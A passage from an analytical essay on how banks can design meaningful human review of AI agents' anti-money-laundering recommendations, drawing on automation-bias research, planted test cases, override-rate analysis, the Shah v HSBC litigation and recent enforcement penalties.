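Both studies found that analysts work faster with a score, but only the later one found that they also perform better. In the earlier experiment, three professionals performed at about chance level when they had the score, though the drop had a p-value of 0.08, significant only by that study's lenient standard. The later experiment deserves more weight because it had more data and a realistic fraud rate. But its analysts always worked without the score first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

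Accuracy is also an unreliable measure here, because with 15% fraud, somebody who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time and beat the analysts in every condition. The score reduced the share of honest buyers the analysts wrongly rejected from 18.7% to 12%, but barely changed the share of fraud they caught, which went from 48.6% to 49.3%. A bank worried about rejecting innocent customers therefore has a reason to show analysts the score.

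The explanations are harder to defend, because in the later study they slowed the analysts down without significantly improving accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues also showed the analysts some fake explanations, based on details such as the seconds on a payment's timestamp, and the analysts performed about as well with those. Yet genuine explanations made them more confident. They were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with an explanation. Asking analysts whether they find explanations helpful is therefore a poor way for a bank to check whether the explanations improve their work.

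Anyone designing an AML review should worry that the analysts escalated only 2.2% of payments with the score on screen, down from 5.9%. Escalation often meant further research or a call to the customer, and it was much more likely to produce the right answer. The score seems to have made analysts confident enough to skip the step that brings in new facts, which Maria would need to be cleared.

Research on language models in AML has not yet tested how human reviewers use the models' output. Torres and colleagues ran their triage system on artificial data and compared it with other software, not with analysts using it. *AMLBench* (2026) is more realistic because its agents trace stolen funds through 24 actual blockchain incidents, but it measures how well the agents trace the money, not what a reviewer does with their report.

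### Experts in other fields

The closest evidence on experts checking AI recommendations comes from other professions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. In 67 of their 560 AI-assisted assessments, an expert changed an initial judgment because the AI contradicted it. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

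Automation bias therefore affected about 7% of the 560 assessments. Because that total includes cases where the AI was right, the rate among cases with bad advice must be higher. Under time pressure, the experts did not give in to bad advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. The sample was too small to test these patterns statistically.

Experts may well resist bad advice better than the participants in most laboratory studies. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that much of the bias comes from people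 who have no reason to check the advice.

AML analysts fall between these groups. They know the work, but an analyst with five minutes per alert and a daily target has some of the same incentives as an online worker paid by the task. The EDPS paper also gives examples of experts who followed bad advice, including a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and were significantly less accurate, at every level of experience, when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

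Tools that set out their evidence can also help analysts considerably. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes a trial with 14 analysts at two provincial securities regulators, looking for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Some worked with standard tools, and the others also had reports that set out the evidence claim by claim. Analysts with the reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43.1% faster, with no significant change in false positives. The trial was small, and the developers were testing their own product. The analysts most valued being able to check each claim separately, which a single risk score doesn't allow.

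Some investigators look for a second source without being told to. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) studied analysts who decide whether the same offender committed several crimes, and found that they frequently checked the AI's suggestions against their traditional methods. Checking this way requires time and access to the underlying records.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

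Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers ask human reviewers to do something people cannot reliably do. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and the most demanding require meaningful human involvement.

He compares the demanding version of human review with the research. Reviewers must be free to override the algorithm, but their overrides are typically wrong. They must understand the algorithm, but explanations can make them trust bad recommendations more. They must also weigh all the relevant information for themselves, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

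Green sees an underlying paradox, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation buys a system because it outperforms its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can also be harder than making one.

He therefore argues that if legislators believe a person will catch the errors, they will allow systems they would otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A bank where 95% of alerts are false has a similar error rate, and it could just as easily blame the analyst who confirmed the closure.

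Green would let people keep a role in these decisions, but he wants an agency to show in writing, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that experiments support the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Green wrote about governments, and a bank is unlikely to seek public approval for its detection methods. But a bank can still produce the evidence before switching the system on, and show it to its supervisor.

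Other researchers accept the evidence but are less pessimistic. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the research mixed, points to operators who caught a machine's errors, and examines why they succeeded. It identifies four conditions, which the EDPS adopts: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. Overrides may do harm on average but still improve decisions when particular people make them. If so, a bank should find out who those people are.

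The best reply in an AML case is that an analyst can obtain facts the system lacks. Bainbridge's paradox is most serious when the person and the machine are judging the same information. An analyst who asks Maria for the bill of sale doesn't need to read transaction patterns better than the model does. This reply holds for investigations and closures, where there is time to ask. It is much weaker for a five-minute triage in which the analyst only reads what the agent wrote, and in that case I think Green is largely right.

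The replies don't refute his point about faulty systems either. In a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS repeated that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into production until its owner has fixed it. A system that proposed closing every flagged account at the invented bank would fail this test, because analysts would have to reject 95% of its proposals. The same system could pass if it only chose which accounts to investigate.

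### Designing the review

The analyst should review the transactions and the customer's file and record a provisional finding before she sees the agent's recommendation. She may then change her mind, but the log should include both findings. Despite his doubts, Green considers this a promising method because experiments have found that people use an algorithm better if they first commit to a preliminary decision. The EDPS suggests it for work that is not urgent, which would include closures but perhaps not a hold on a payment that is about to be sent.

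A provisional finding helps partly because it gives the analyst something to defend. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants had initially disagreed with the AI. They switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases when they were least confident in their own, and in 35.9% when they were most confident. But confident analysts can be wrong, and a stubborn one will resist good advice as well as bad, so the bank has to check whether the advice she resists is right.

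An AI agent chooses what goes into the file before the analyst sees it, so getting the order of the screens right is not enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone. If an agent never retrieved the note of Maria's call about selling her car, its report will still seem complete. The analyst therefore needs a list of the records that the agent searched, and direct access to them. Torres and colleagues make their model list separately the evidence for its conclusion, the evidence against it, and what is missing. This format seems sensible, though nobody tested it on analysts.

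The evidence for requiring written reasons is weaker. Green lists written justification for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. Prompts to reflect have had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection reduced over-reliance. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who answered reflective questions still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Showing them the AI's confidence level worked better.

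If a bank does require reasons, it should require them for both agreement and disagreement. Otherwise agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing, as in the labelling experiment. The bank could ask analysts to record which innocent explanation they considered and which record rules it out. Even an entry such as "Sale of property, not checked" would help a colleague see what to do next. Analysts should write the reasons themselves, since a reason drafted by the agent doesn't show that the analyst considered the case.

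The bank should add a second reviewer for closures. The EDPS calls this the four-eyes principle, and its checklist lists the withdrawal of funds as an example of a decision that more than one person should examine independently. The second reviewer can either check the first one's work or judge the case without seeing the first finding. The latter takes longer but prevents the second reviewer from simply following the first.

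At the invented bank, 2,220 cases would reach the second reviewer. At 20 minutes each, they would take 740 hours, adding about 14% to the original workload. If the second reviewer were as good as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, the number of innocent customers restricted would fall from about 1,500 to 150, but 72 more launderers would escape. The share of restricted customers who are innocent would fall from two in three to about one in five.

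Real gains will be smaller because two people with the same training, looking at the same recommendation, make many of the same mistakes. If the second reviewer always confirmed the first, the bank would spend 740 hours and gain nothing. Reviewers may still judge cases somewhat independently. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, pairs of fraud analysts agreed on only 77% of a small shared set of cases without a score, and on 63% with one.

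Analysts also need the authority to overrule the system, in practice as well as on paper. The EDPS describes a Polish scheme, used from 2014 to 2019, in which an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers were officially allowed to change a jobseeker's category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

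Reviewers also pick up on what their employer wants. In experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS cites, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a bank praises analysts for closing accounts and questions them for clearing customers, they will lean towards closing accounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that where an employer measures throughput, overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career. For an AML team, this means counting a well-documented clearance as finished work and judging it by what the analyst could have known at the time.

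All of this takes time, so the bank has to limit how many cases each analyst handles. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, without giving a number, as well as no other duties during review and rotation between tasks to prevent habit. An analyst with seven and a half working hours can review about 22 alerts a day at 20 minutes each, against 90 at five minutes, though no study cited here establishes that 22 is safe.

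A bank also cannot work out the staffing it needs from the accuracy a software company advertises. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. For 15,785 alerts, that gap in review rates would mean about 1,500 more reviews, or 500 hours at 20 minutes each. A likely reason is that some systems are better than others at identifying their own doubtful answers.

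### Planted test cases

A bank can measure its reviewers' accuracy by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with X-ray screeners. According to the EDPS, software inserts images of fictional threats into the scans at unpredictable intervals, then immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. This keeps screeners alert and records how often they miss a threat.

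An AML team needs to plant errors in both directions. In some test cases, the agent should recommend clearing a customer whose records contain a laundering pattern. In others, it should recommend closing the account of a customer whose file contains an innocent explanation. The set should also include a few correct recommendations, because otherwise an analyst who rejects everything would get full marks. The bank can build the cases from old files in which the truth later came out, changing the names and details.

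A planted case could leak into the real process, so the software must intercept the analyst's decision before it restricts a real account or produces a SAR about an invented person. Analysts should know that the programme exists, but not which cases belong to it. If analysts can spot the planted cases, the bank will measure how they behave when they know they are being tested.

A few cases give only a rough estimate of an analyst's detection rate. If she catches 14 of 20 wrong recommendations, the best estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, which is too wide for ranking her against colleagues. If ten analysts together catch 140 of 200, the interval is about 63% to 76%, which is narrow enough to judge the process. If one in every 50 alerts carries a planted wrong recommendation, an analyst who reviews 22 alerts a day would need about nine weeks to see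 20.

Once the programme is running, the bank can use it to settle questions that the published research leaves open. It can raise the daily workload for some analysts to see at what point detection falls, or show half the team the recommendation at the start of each review and the other half at the end. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist, which can show that an override button exists but not that anyone presses it at the right time. It also warns that good testing requires expertise in running experiments with people, which few compliance departments have.

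### Reading an override rate

Many firms will find it easier to count how often analysts reject the system's recommendations, but this override rate is hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. The EDPS notes that the figure may reflect justified trust but also raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgment.

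*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates four outcomes that the single figure combines: a reviewer can follow a right recommendation, reject a wrong one, follow a wrong one or reject a right one. Three invented banks, each with 1,000 recommendations, show why the distinction matters.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 20 | 10 |
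| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 0 | 190 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 180 | 230 |

Banks A and B have the same override rate, even though A has a good model and alert reviewers while B has a poor model and passive ones. Bank C looks the most independent, but its analysts do more harm than good.

A minimum override rate would be a bad target because analysts could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a similar concern that efforts to correct automation bias could create a systematic bias against the AI's output. Green notes that some regulators' guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, which gives firms a reason to want more disagreement.

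Planted cases make the override rate much more useful. Write r for the override rate, w for the share of real recommendations that are wrong, a for the share of wrong recommendations that analysts reject and b for the share of right ones that they reject. Then

r = wa + (1 − w)b

and, as long as a is larger than b,

w = (r − b) / (a − b).

A bank's analysts might override 2% of the system's real recommendations and reject 1% of the correct recommendations in the planted set. If they also reject 70% of the wrong recommendations in that set, about 1.4% of the real recommendations are wrong, and the analysts catch most of them. If they reject only 11%, about 10% of the real recommendations are wrong, and nearly all of them get through.

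The estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, a will be too high and the system will look better than it is. When a is close to b, the formula becomes useless. The analysts are then hardly distinguishing right from wrong, which is a more urgent problem for the bank than the lack of an estimate. Re-examining a sample of real closed accounts provides a separate check.

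The log of provisional findings also helps the bank tell whether an analyst relied on the agent. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a count of accepted recommendations cannot distinguish a person who relied on the AI from one who had reached the same view alone. If the analyst recorded "close" before she saw the agent's "close", she agreed independently. If she recorded "clear" and then switched, the bank can look at what changed her mind.

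The bank should also count overrides by direction. If analysts often turn a proposed clearance into a restriction and almost never do the reverse, they may have noticed something the system misses, or they may be afraid of clearing the wrong person. Planted cases with innocent customers can help the bank tell these apart, because frightened analysts will restrict those customers too.

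## Naming who answers for the decision

Suppose an analyst at Maria's bank confirms an agent's mistaken recommendation to close her account. Answering for that mistake can mean explaining it, bearing a penalty, or having the power to correct it. In a small bank, one manager might do all three. When software makes most of the decision, these roles are split among different people, and some may belong to nobody.

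The analyst can explain what she saw in the file, but not why the model gave Maria a score of 91. The supplier's engineers may understand the score, but they have no contract with Maria and can't reopen her account. The manager who set the threshold for recommending closure at 90 could change it, but may never hear about Maria's case.

| | Can explain | May bear | Can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Her own finding | Discipline at work; in the UK, prosecution for not passing on a suspicion | One case, if she has authority to override |
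| Reporting officer | Why he suspected the customer | In the UK, up to five years in prison for failing to report | Whether the bank files a SAR |
| Senior managers | Thresholds, staffing, choice of software | Fines or bans from the regulator | The process, for every customer |
| Supplier | How the software works | Mostly what its contract with the bank provides | The software |
| Bank | The decision as a whole | Fines and damages | The account, the records, compensation |

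At Metro Bank, a British high-street bank, the staff who noticed a fault in the automated transaction monitoring could not correct it. The bank had automated its monitoring in 2016, but an error in the data feed caused the system to skip payments made on the day a customer opened an account, and later payments until the account record updated. Junior staff raised concerns in 2017 and 2018, but the bank did not put in a fix until July 2019. The FCA fined it £16.7 million in 2024.

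### Shah v HSBC

English judges have considered whether a computer can suspect a customer, in a case that began in July 2006, when Jayesh Shah, a businessman living in Zimbabwe, moved about $28 million from Crédit Agricole in Geneva to HSBC's private bank in London. He told his account manager that somebody was trying to get at his Geneva account and that he would soon want to send the money back. When he asked for the transfer in September, HSBC refused, saying only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations".

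HSBC had sent the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR) and was waiting for their consent. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that moves money it suspects to be criminal risks prosecution unless it first reports the suspicion and gets consent. HSBC delayed four payments this way over the next few months. The dates come from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010).

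| Shah's instruction | Amount | SAR | Consent | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2006 | $28,807,432.88 | 21 September | 2 October | 3 October |
| 26 September 2006 | $7,282.50 | 28 September | Shah cancelled on 29 September | Never |
| 6 February 2007 | $8,904,910.65 | 7 February | 14 February | 15 February |
| 28 February 2007 | £457,956.66 | 28 February | 2 March | 5 March |

According to Shah, the most harm came from the smallest payment, which he owed to a former employee. When the money did not arrive, the former employee went to the Zimbabwean police. Zimbabwe's central bank later seized Shah's investments there and returned them two months later, without the interest. Shah and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million. By the time of the trial, both sides accepted that the money in the couple's accounts was not criminal.

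HSBC's defence was that it had suspected money laundering, and the legal threshold for suspicion is low. A person suspects if he thinks there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. Vague unease is not enough, but he does not need reasonable grounds.

The Court of Appeal had already applied this test to banks in *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank Plc & Ors* (2006). The customer wanted to buy mobile phones for £235,000 and sell them for £215,000, an apparent loss of £20,000 that reclaiming £35,000 of tax would have turned into a profit of £15,000. The bank refused to make the payment and would not say why, and the judges declined to order it to pay. They reasoned that a bank employee either suspects or does not, and that whether he had good grounds was irrelevant.

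Shah therefore challenged the suspicion on other grounds, arguing that it was irrational, mistaken and the result of the bank's own carelessness. He also argued that if a computer program had generated it, there was "no suspicion held by a human being", so the Act did not apply.

In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2009), Mr Justice Hamblen in the High Court rejected all of these arguments and dismissed the claim without a trial. He thought the point about computers "may well be correct" if no human held the suspicion. But HSBC's solicitor had given evidence that at least three employees suspected each payment, and the judge thought people would inevitably take part in any decision to report.

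In 2010 the Court of Appeal agreed with him about the computer. Lord Justice Longmore accepted that the law on a mechanical suspicion might be "less clear in theory", but found it "almost impossible to suppose" that a bank could send a report with no human input.

Shah nevertheless won that appeal, because HSBC had to prove its suspicion. The bank had offered only its solicitor's statement that unnamed employees had been suspicious. Longmore thought accepting this would give every bank "carte blanche" to refuse its customers' instructions without any court looking into it, and he let the case go to trial.

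The central issue at trial in the High Court case *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012) was the state of mind of Michael Wigley, the nominated officer who had decided to report Shah. Wigley gave evidence over six days, and Mr Justice Supperstone listed seven things he had weighed. Colleagues who knew the account were suspicious. The money had gone to London and straight back, Shah's explanation seemed improbable, and the sum was the largest for which Wigley had ever had to seek consent. The bank had reported concerns about the account before, Wigley did not know the money's original source, and Shah lived in Zimbabwe.

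Several of these reasons proved weak. Wigley had written no note of why he was reporting Shah, and the SAR, which a clerk had drafted, left out some of what he told the court. He admitted that it was very poorly worded. He also accepted that the round trip would not have looked like laundering if he had known that somebody had verified Shah's explanation. On the day of the first SAR, Shah's account manager told a colleague by telephone that she had checked the story with Crédit Agricole, but Wigley did not know about the call.

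Supperstone dismissed the claim. He found Wigley "a patently honest witness" and accepted that he had suspected money laundering. He held that the contract between bank and customer contained an unwritten term letting HSBC refuse a payment it suspected was money laundering until it had consent. He also found that HSBC had no duty to give Shah the details he wanted, and that the losses in Zimbabwe had other causes and were not foreseeable.

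So Shah lost, although his money was clean and his own account manager had checked his story. His barrister had asked who should bear the loss when an innocent customer suffers, and on these facts the customer bore it. The court required HSBC to produce a person who could explain his suspicion, but it tested only whether that person was honest. If the person was careless, the customer could not recover for it, and only the bank or its regulator could impose consequences.

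Wigley agreed that the bank had no separate reason to suspect the third and fourth payments, and that it reported them only because it had reported the first two. A rule that raises an alert on any previously reported customer also keeps a suspicion going solely because of an earlier report, but without anyone having to decide on it.

### Whether an AI agent can suspect Maria

Longmore's remark about human input fitted the way banks worked at the time. Wigley's office received about 10,000 internal reports a year and sent roughly 4,500 of them on to the authorities. One person working 1,700 hours a year would have had about ten minutes for each. Starling's agent takes 17 seconds per alert. At that speed, software could process 10,000 in two days, and the bank would then have to decide how long the reporting officer should spend on each.

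If the officer reads the agent's draft, looks at the records behind it and comes to suspect Maria, he has little to worry about under the *Shah* judgments. Wigley relied on a clerk's draft and on his colleagues' opinions. The officer can use an agent's draft in the same way, so long as he makes the decision himself.

The case is harder if the officer approves 200 drafts with one click. There is some human input, which is all Longmore mentioned, but Hamblen had asked for a suspicion held by a human being. The officer could respond with statistics. About one in twenty flagged customers at the invented bank launders money, so he could honestly think there was a more than fanciful possibility that any particular one did. The test is low enough to make that argument respectable, but he must actually have thought this about Maria, and a barrister would ask him what he remembered of her.

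Hamblen also discussed a bank that suspects one customer but reports another through a clerical error. He suggested that the bank never genuinely suspected the second person. An agent that confuses two customers with the same name could put a bank in that position, and an officer who had approved the draft without reading it would struggle to show that he suspected the right customer.

If the agent files the SAR and freezes the account with nobody involved, the bank is in a situation that the judges thought would never matter. It might argue that its managers formed the suspicion in advance, when they decided which patterns should trigger a report. That is more plausible for a rule that a manager wrote and understood than for a model's score. But Supperstone asked which natural person stood for the bank, and chose Wigley because he controlled the decision to report and used his own judgment.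 A manager who approved a rule in March, and had never heard of Maria when it flagged her in October, does not fit that description well.

HSBC had the right to refuse Shah's payment only because it suspected him. If software freezes Maria's account at two in the morning and the officer first reads the file at nine, a British bank might have no right to refuse her payments during those seven hours. The bank could address this by adding a term that lets it briefly hold payments for automated checks. It should be careful about much broader terms, because HSBC also relied on clauses excluding its liability, and Supperstone refused to enforce them when the bank brought no evidence that they were reasonable.

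Leaving the file unread does not protect the officer either. In the UK, a nominated officer can commit an offence by failing to report when a colleague's disclosure gave him reasonable grounds for suspicion, even if he did not suspect anything. US banks must also report when they have "reason to suspect". The duty to report can therefore arise when nobody suspects anything, whereas the right to refuse a payment, at least in *Shah*, came from somebody's actual suspicion.

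### The people above the reporting officer

Wigley's immediate superior, Mr Brownlee, was the money laundering reporting officer for HSBC's British companies and had delegated decisions on individual reports to Wigley. Wigley worked for a different HSBC company from the private bank, and at trial nobody could produce a document in which the private bank appointed him. Brownlee agreed that Wigley was "technically" not its nominated officer, but Supperstone held that he was, because everyone had treated him as such. A bank that lets an agent prepare its SARs can avoid this argument with a signed page that names the person who decides and the deputy, and lists the decisions that person may delegate.

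British law now places more responsibility on people at Brownlee's level. Under the senior managers regime, the FCA must approve a bank's money laundering reporting officer before she takes the job, and the bank must make a senior manager responsible for its policies against financial crime. The FCA can penalise a senior manager if the bank broke a rule in her area and she failed to take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken. The FCA has to prove this, so she is not automatically liable for every account an agent wrongly freezes.

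The meaning of "reasonable steps" is unsettled when a senior manager relies on an AI agent. The manager would presumably need to know how often the agent is wrong, who tested it and who can switch it off. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI.

American banks must appoint a compliance officer, known as the BSA officer after the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The officer can be personally liable. In 2017 Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, settled a case with the US government by paying $250,000 and accepting a three-year ban from compliance work at such companies.

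Making the officer personally liable does little good if the bank can overrule her. On 13 October 2026 FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America. The OCC, which regulates national banks, imposed another of $750 million, but IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) explains that FinCEN credited this towards its own penalty, so the bank does not owe the sum of the two. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), FinCEN found that, to keep the revenue, the bank had softened its compliance staff's advice to drop a customer. The risks continued after the matter had reached the BSA officer and the head of the business concerned.

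Law360 reports that in 2022 a bank's compliance staff wanted to close suspicious accounts belonging to a large online car-auction customer that had drawn more than 100 fraud complaints. Before that report, the OCC (2024) had ordered the bank to fix deficiencies in the BSA officer's role, among other failings.

Reports differ on whether Bank of America accepted the findings. IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures* reports that the bank admitted to FinCEN that it had wilfully broken the law. Boston 25 News' *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion fine for overlooking money laundering* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the bank neither admitted nor denied the accusations. The two articles may describe different settlements, since the bank reached several that day.

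### When the bank bought the software

A firm that buys a system is still responsible for using it properly. The European Union's AML Regulation will make a firm fully liable for what a contractor does on its behalf. It also bars the firm from outsourcing decisions such as whether to take on a customer, what risk profile to assign the customer, and which criteria to use for detecting suspicious transactions. A bank that licenses an agent and runs it on its own computers may not be outsourcing under the Regulation, but then it has even less reason to blame the supplier.

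Suppliers design their products with this in mind. FIS promises that an analyst must confirm every case, which protects customers if the analyst has time to think. It also leaves the decision, and most of the blame for it, with the bank. The main exception is in EU data protection law. After the SCHUFA ruling, a supplier that calculates scores on its own account may have to answer for a score that its clients rely on heavily.

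Supervisors often find problems with bought-in tools. In an opinion, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that more than half of the submissions to its database of serious AML weaknesses suggest that improper use of compliance technology caused the failures "at least in part". The opinion attributes the problems to a lack of expertise inside firms, poor governance and too little oversight. The EBA's press release, *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025), also attributes them to careless users.

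The figure does not show that the tools make firms worse at catching launderers. The database records only failures, so it leaves out every firm whose software worked. Since most firms now use such software, the software would turn up in many failures even if it seldom caused them. The opinion's explanation is more useful than its percentage because banks can act on the explanation. If a bank's employees cannot explain how a product reaches its results, the bank will struggle to notice when those results get worse.

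The bank therefore needs a contract that gives it a complete log of each case, notice before the supplier changes the model, and permission to test the system with planted cases. The contract should also require the supplier to provide someone who can explain the system to a regulator or a court. A supplier may refuse, for commercial reasons, to reveal how its model works. A bank that accepts this must answer for scores it cannot explain, so it would do better to use them only to decide which alerts an analyst reads first.

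### Do fines make banks block too much?

Banks and their critics often agree that AML penalties encourage banks to drop customers at the slightest doubt. A simple calculation shows why this could be true. Write p for the chance that a customer launders money, L for what the bank expects to lose by keeping a launderer, and C for what it loses by dropping an innocent customer. Dropping her is cheaper for the bank when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

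p > C / (C + L).

Suppose L is $10,000 and C is $100, the profit the invented bank would lose by dropping an ordinary customer. The bank would then be better off financially if it dropped anyone whose chance of being a launderer is above 1%. The customers it flags have a 5% chance, so it would drop them all. But an innocent customer might lose $2,000 through late fees and missed wages. If the bank had to cover that loss too, C would be $2,100 and the threshold would rise to about 17%, so a flag alone would no longer justify dropping a customer.

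By the same calculation, the bank would keep a customer who brings in $50,000 until the chance of laundering passed 83%. The same penalties can therefore make a bank too quick to drop Maria and too slow to drop a lucrative business. FinCEN's findings about Bank of America fit the claim about lucrative businesses, but they are little evidence about customers like Maria, because nobody has shown from these cases how many ordinary customers the bank dropped out of fear.

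The fines are mostly for weak systems. Metro Bank's software skipped payments. UBS's American brokerage paid $125 million in August 2026, largely because it had not made changes it agreed to in 2018, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026). According to FinCEN, Bank of America had adjusted its monitoring to suit its staffing. When it eventually lowered its alert thresholds, it expected to have twice as many investigations and to need about 750 more employees.

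None of this requires a bank to close accounts based on a score. Legal 500 reports that FinCEN noted in the Bank of America case that closer monitoring or limits on certain products are acceptable alternatives to closure, provided the bank responds in proportion to the risk. A manager who closes every doubtful account for fear of a fine is going further than FinCEN asked, but the analyst may not know that if she hears only the size of the penalty.

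There is better evidence that penalties lead to more alerts and more reports. Merrill, Bank of America's brokerage business, lowered an automated threshold in December 2023. It then reviewed activity that nobody had investigated and filed numerous SARs, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. Those reports were overdue, and lowering the threshold was probably right. But a lower threshold also flags more innocent people, and a bank that does not hire enough analysts to clear them will leave them waiting or restrict them without properly reviewing their cases.

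AI lets banks write extra suspicious activity reports with almost no effort. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity* describes a warning from AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that receives these reports. Its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports and was concerned that banks might be filing in bulk just to avoid penalties. Industry sources said AUSTRAC had privately reprimanded a major bank. AUSTRAC would have to read the extra reports, so its complaint is good evidence that they are a burden, though the article gives no count.

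A bank bears hardly any of the burden when it files too many reports, and little of Maria's loss when it wrongly restricts her. A penalty for wrongful restrictions would raise C. American authorities have begun to apply some pressure in that direction. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) cites reports that federal prosecutors subpoenaed banks for the names of customers whose accounts the banks had closed, and for the reasons. It also covers an $80 million FinCEN penalty against the broker Canaccord Genuity in March. Together, these give a compliance officer cause to worry about being too strict or too lenient, and a strong reason to record why she made each decision.

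### A record that someone else can follow

Wigley had to explain in court what he had been thinking more than five years earlier, relying on little more than a clerk's document and his memory. An agent has no memory of the case, so if the bank did not save a record of what the agent did, nobody can reliably recover it later. Running the case again may give a different answer, because a language model's output can vary between runs, the supplier may have replaced the model, and Maria's file will have changed.

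The bank should therefore save the output the analyst saw, along with the data as they stood at that moment. An entry for Maria might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Rule 14, version 3: customer sent on more than 80% of a large transfer within a day |
| Score | 91, from model version 6.2; threshold 90 |
| Records the agent searched | Account history, customer file, device log |
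| Records it did not search | Notes of telephone calls |
| Agent's recommendation | Close the account (full text saved) |
| Analyst's provisional finding | Possible private sale; ask the customer |
| Decision | Hold the $9,000 payment until noon on Thursday; leave the account open |
| Decided by | Named analyst, Wednesday, 9:40 |
| What would change the decision | Proof of the car sale; hospital invoice |

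The fourth row would have helped Shah, because Wigley would have seen that nobody had checked with the account manager and could have called her before he sent the SAR. The next analyst can see what to look for in the last row, so Maria does not have to explain herself from the beginning to each new person.

The bank should keep any record of a SAR separately and let fewer people see it, because an employee who reads it to Maria over the telephone could commit the offence of tipping off. The reasoning should still make sense after a lawyer has removed the names. HSBC gave Shah anonymised copies of its internal messages. How much a bank must disclose depends on the case; in this one, Clifford Chance's *Suspicious Minds* (2011) reports, the Court of Appeal wanted enough to establish that the bank had been suspicious when it made the report.

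Records of individual cases do not show who configured the system, so the bank should record who approved each threshold, what test results they had seen, and how many launderers they expected it to miss and innocent customers they expected it to flag. FinCEN criticised Bank of America because, for most of the period in question, it had no objective limit on how much suspicious activity its monitoring could miss. A bank could usefully also set a limit on how many customers it wrongly restricts.

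It should also log each warning about the system, the name of the manager who received it, and what that manager did in response. Bank of America's own validation reports repeatedly identified badly set risk weights. In 2021 the bank recalibrated the weights, lowering them overall, and described the exercise as "case load reduction".

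## Freezing money while a check is under way

In the sample record of Maria's case, the analyst held a $9,000 payment until noon on Thursday and left the account open. If the analyst had frozen the account, Maria could not have bought groceries while the bank looked into the sale of a car.

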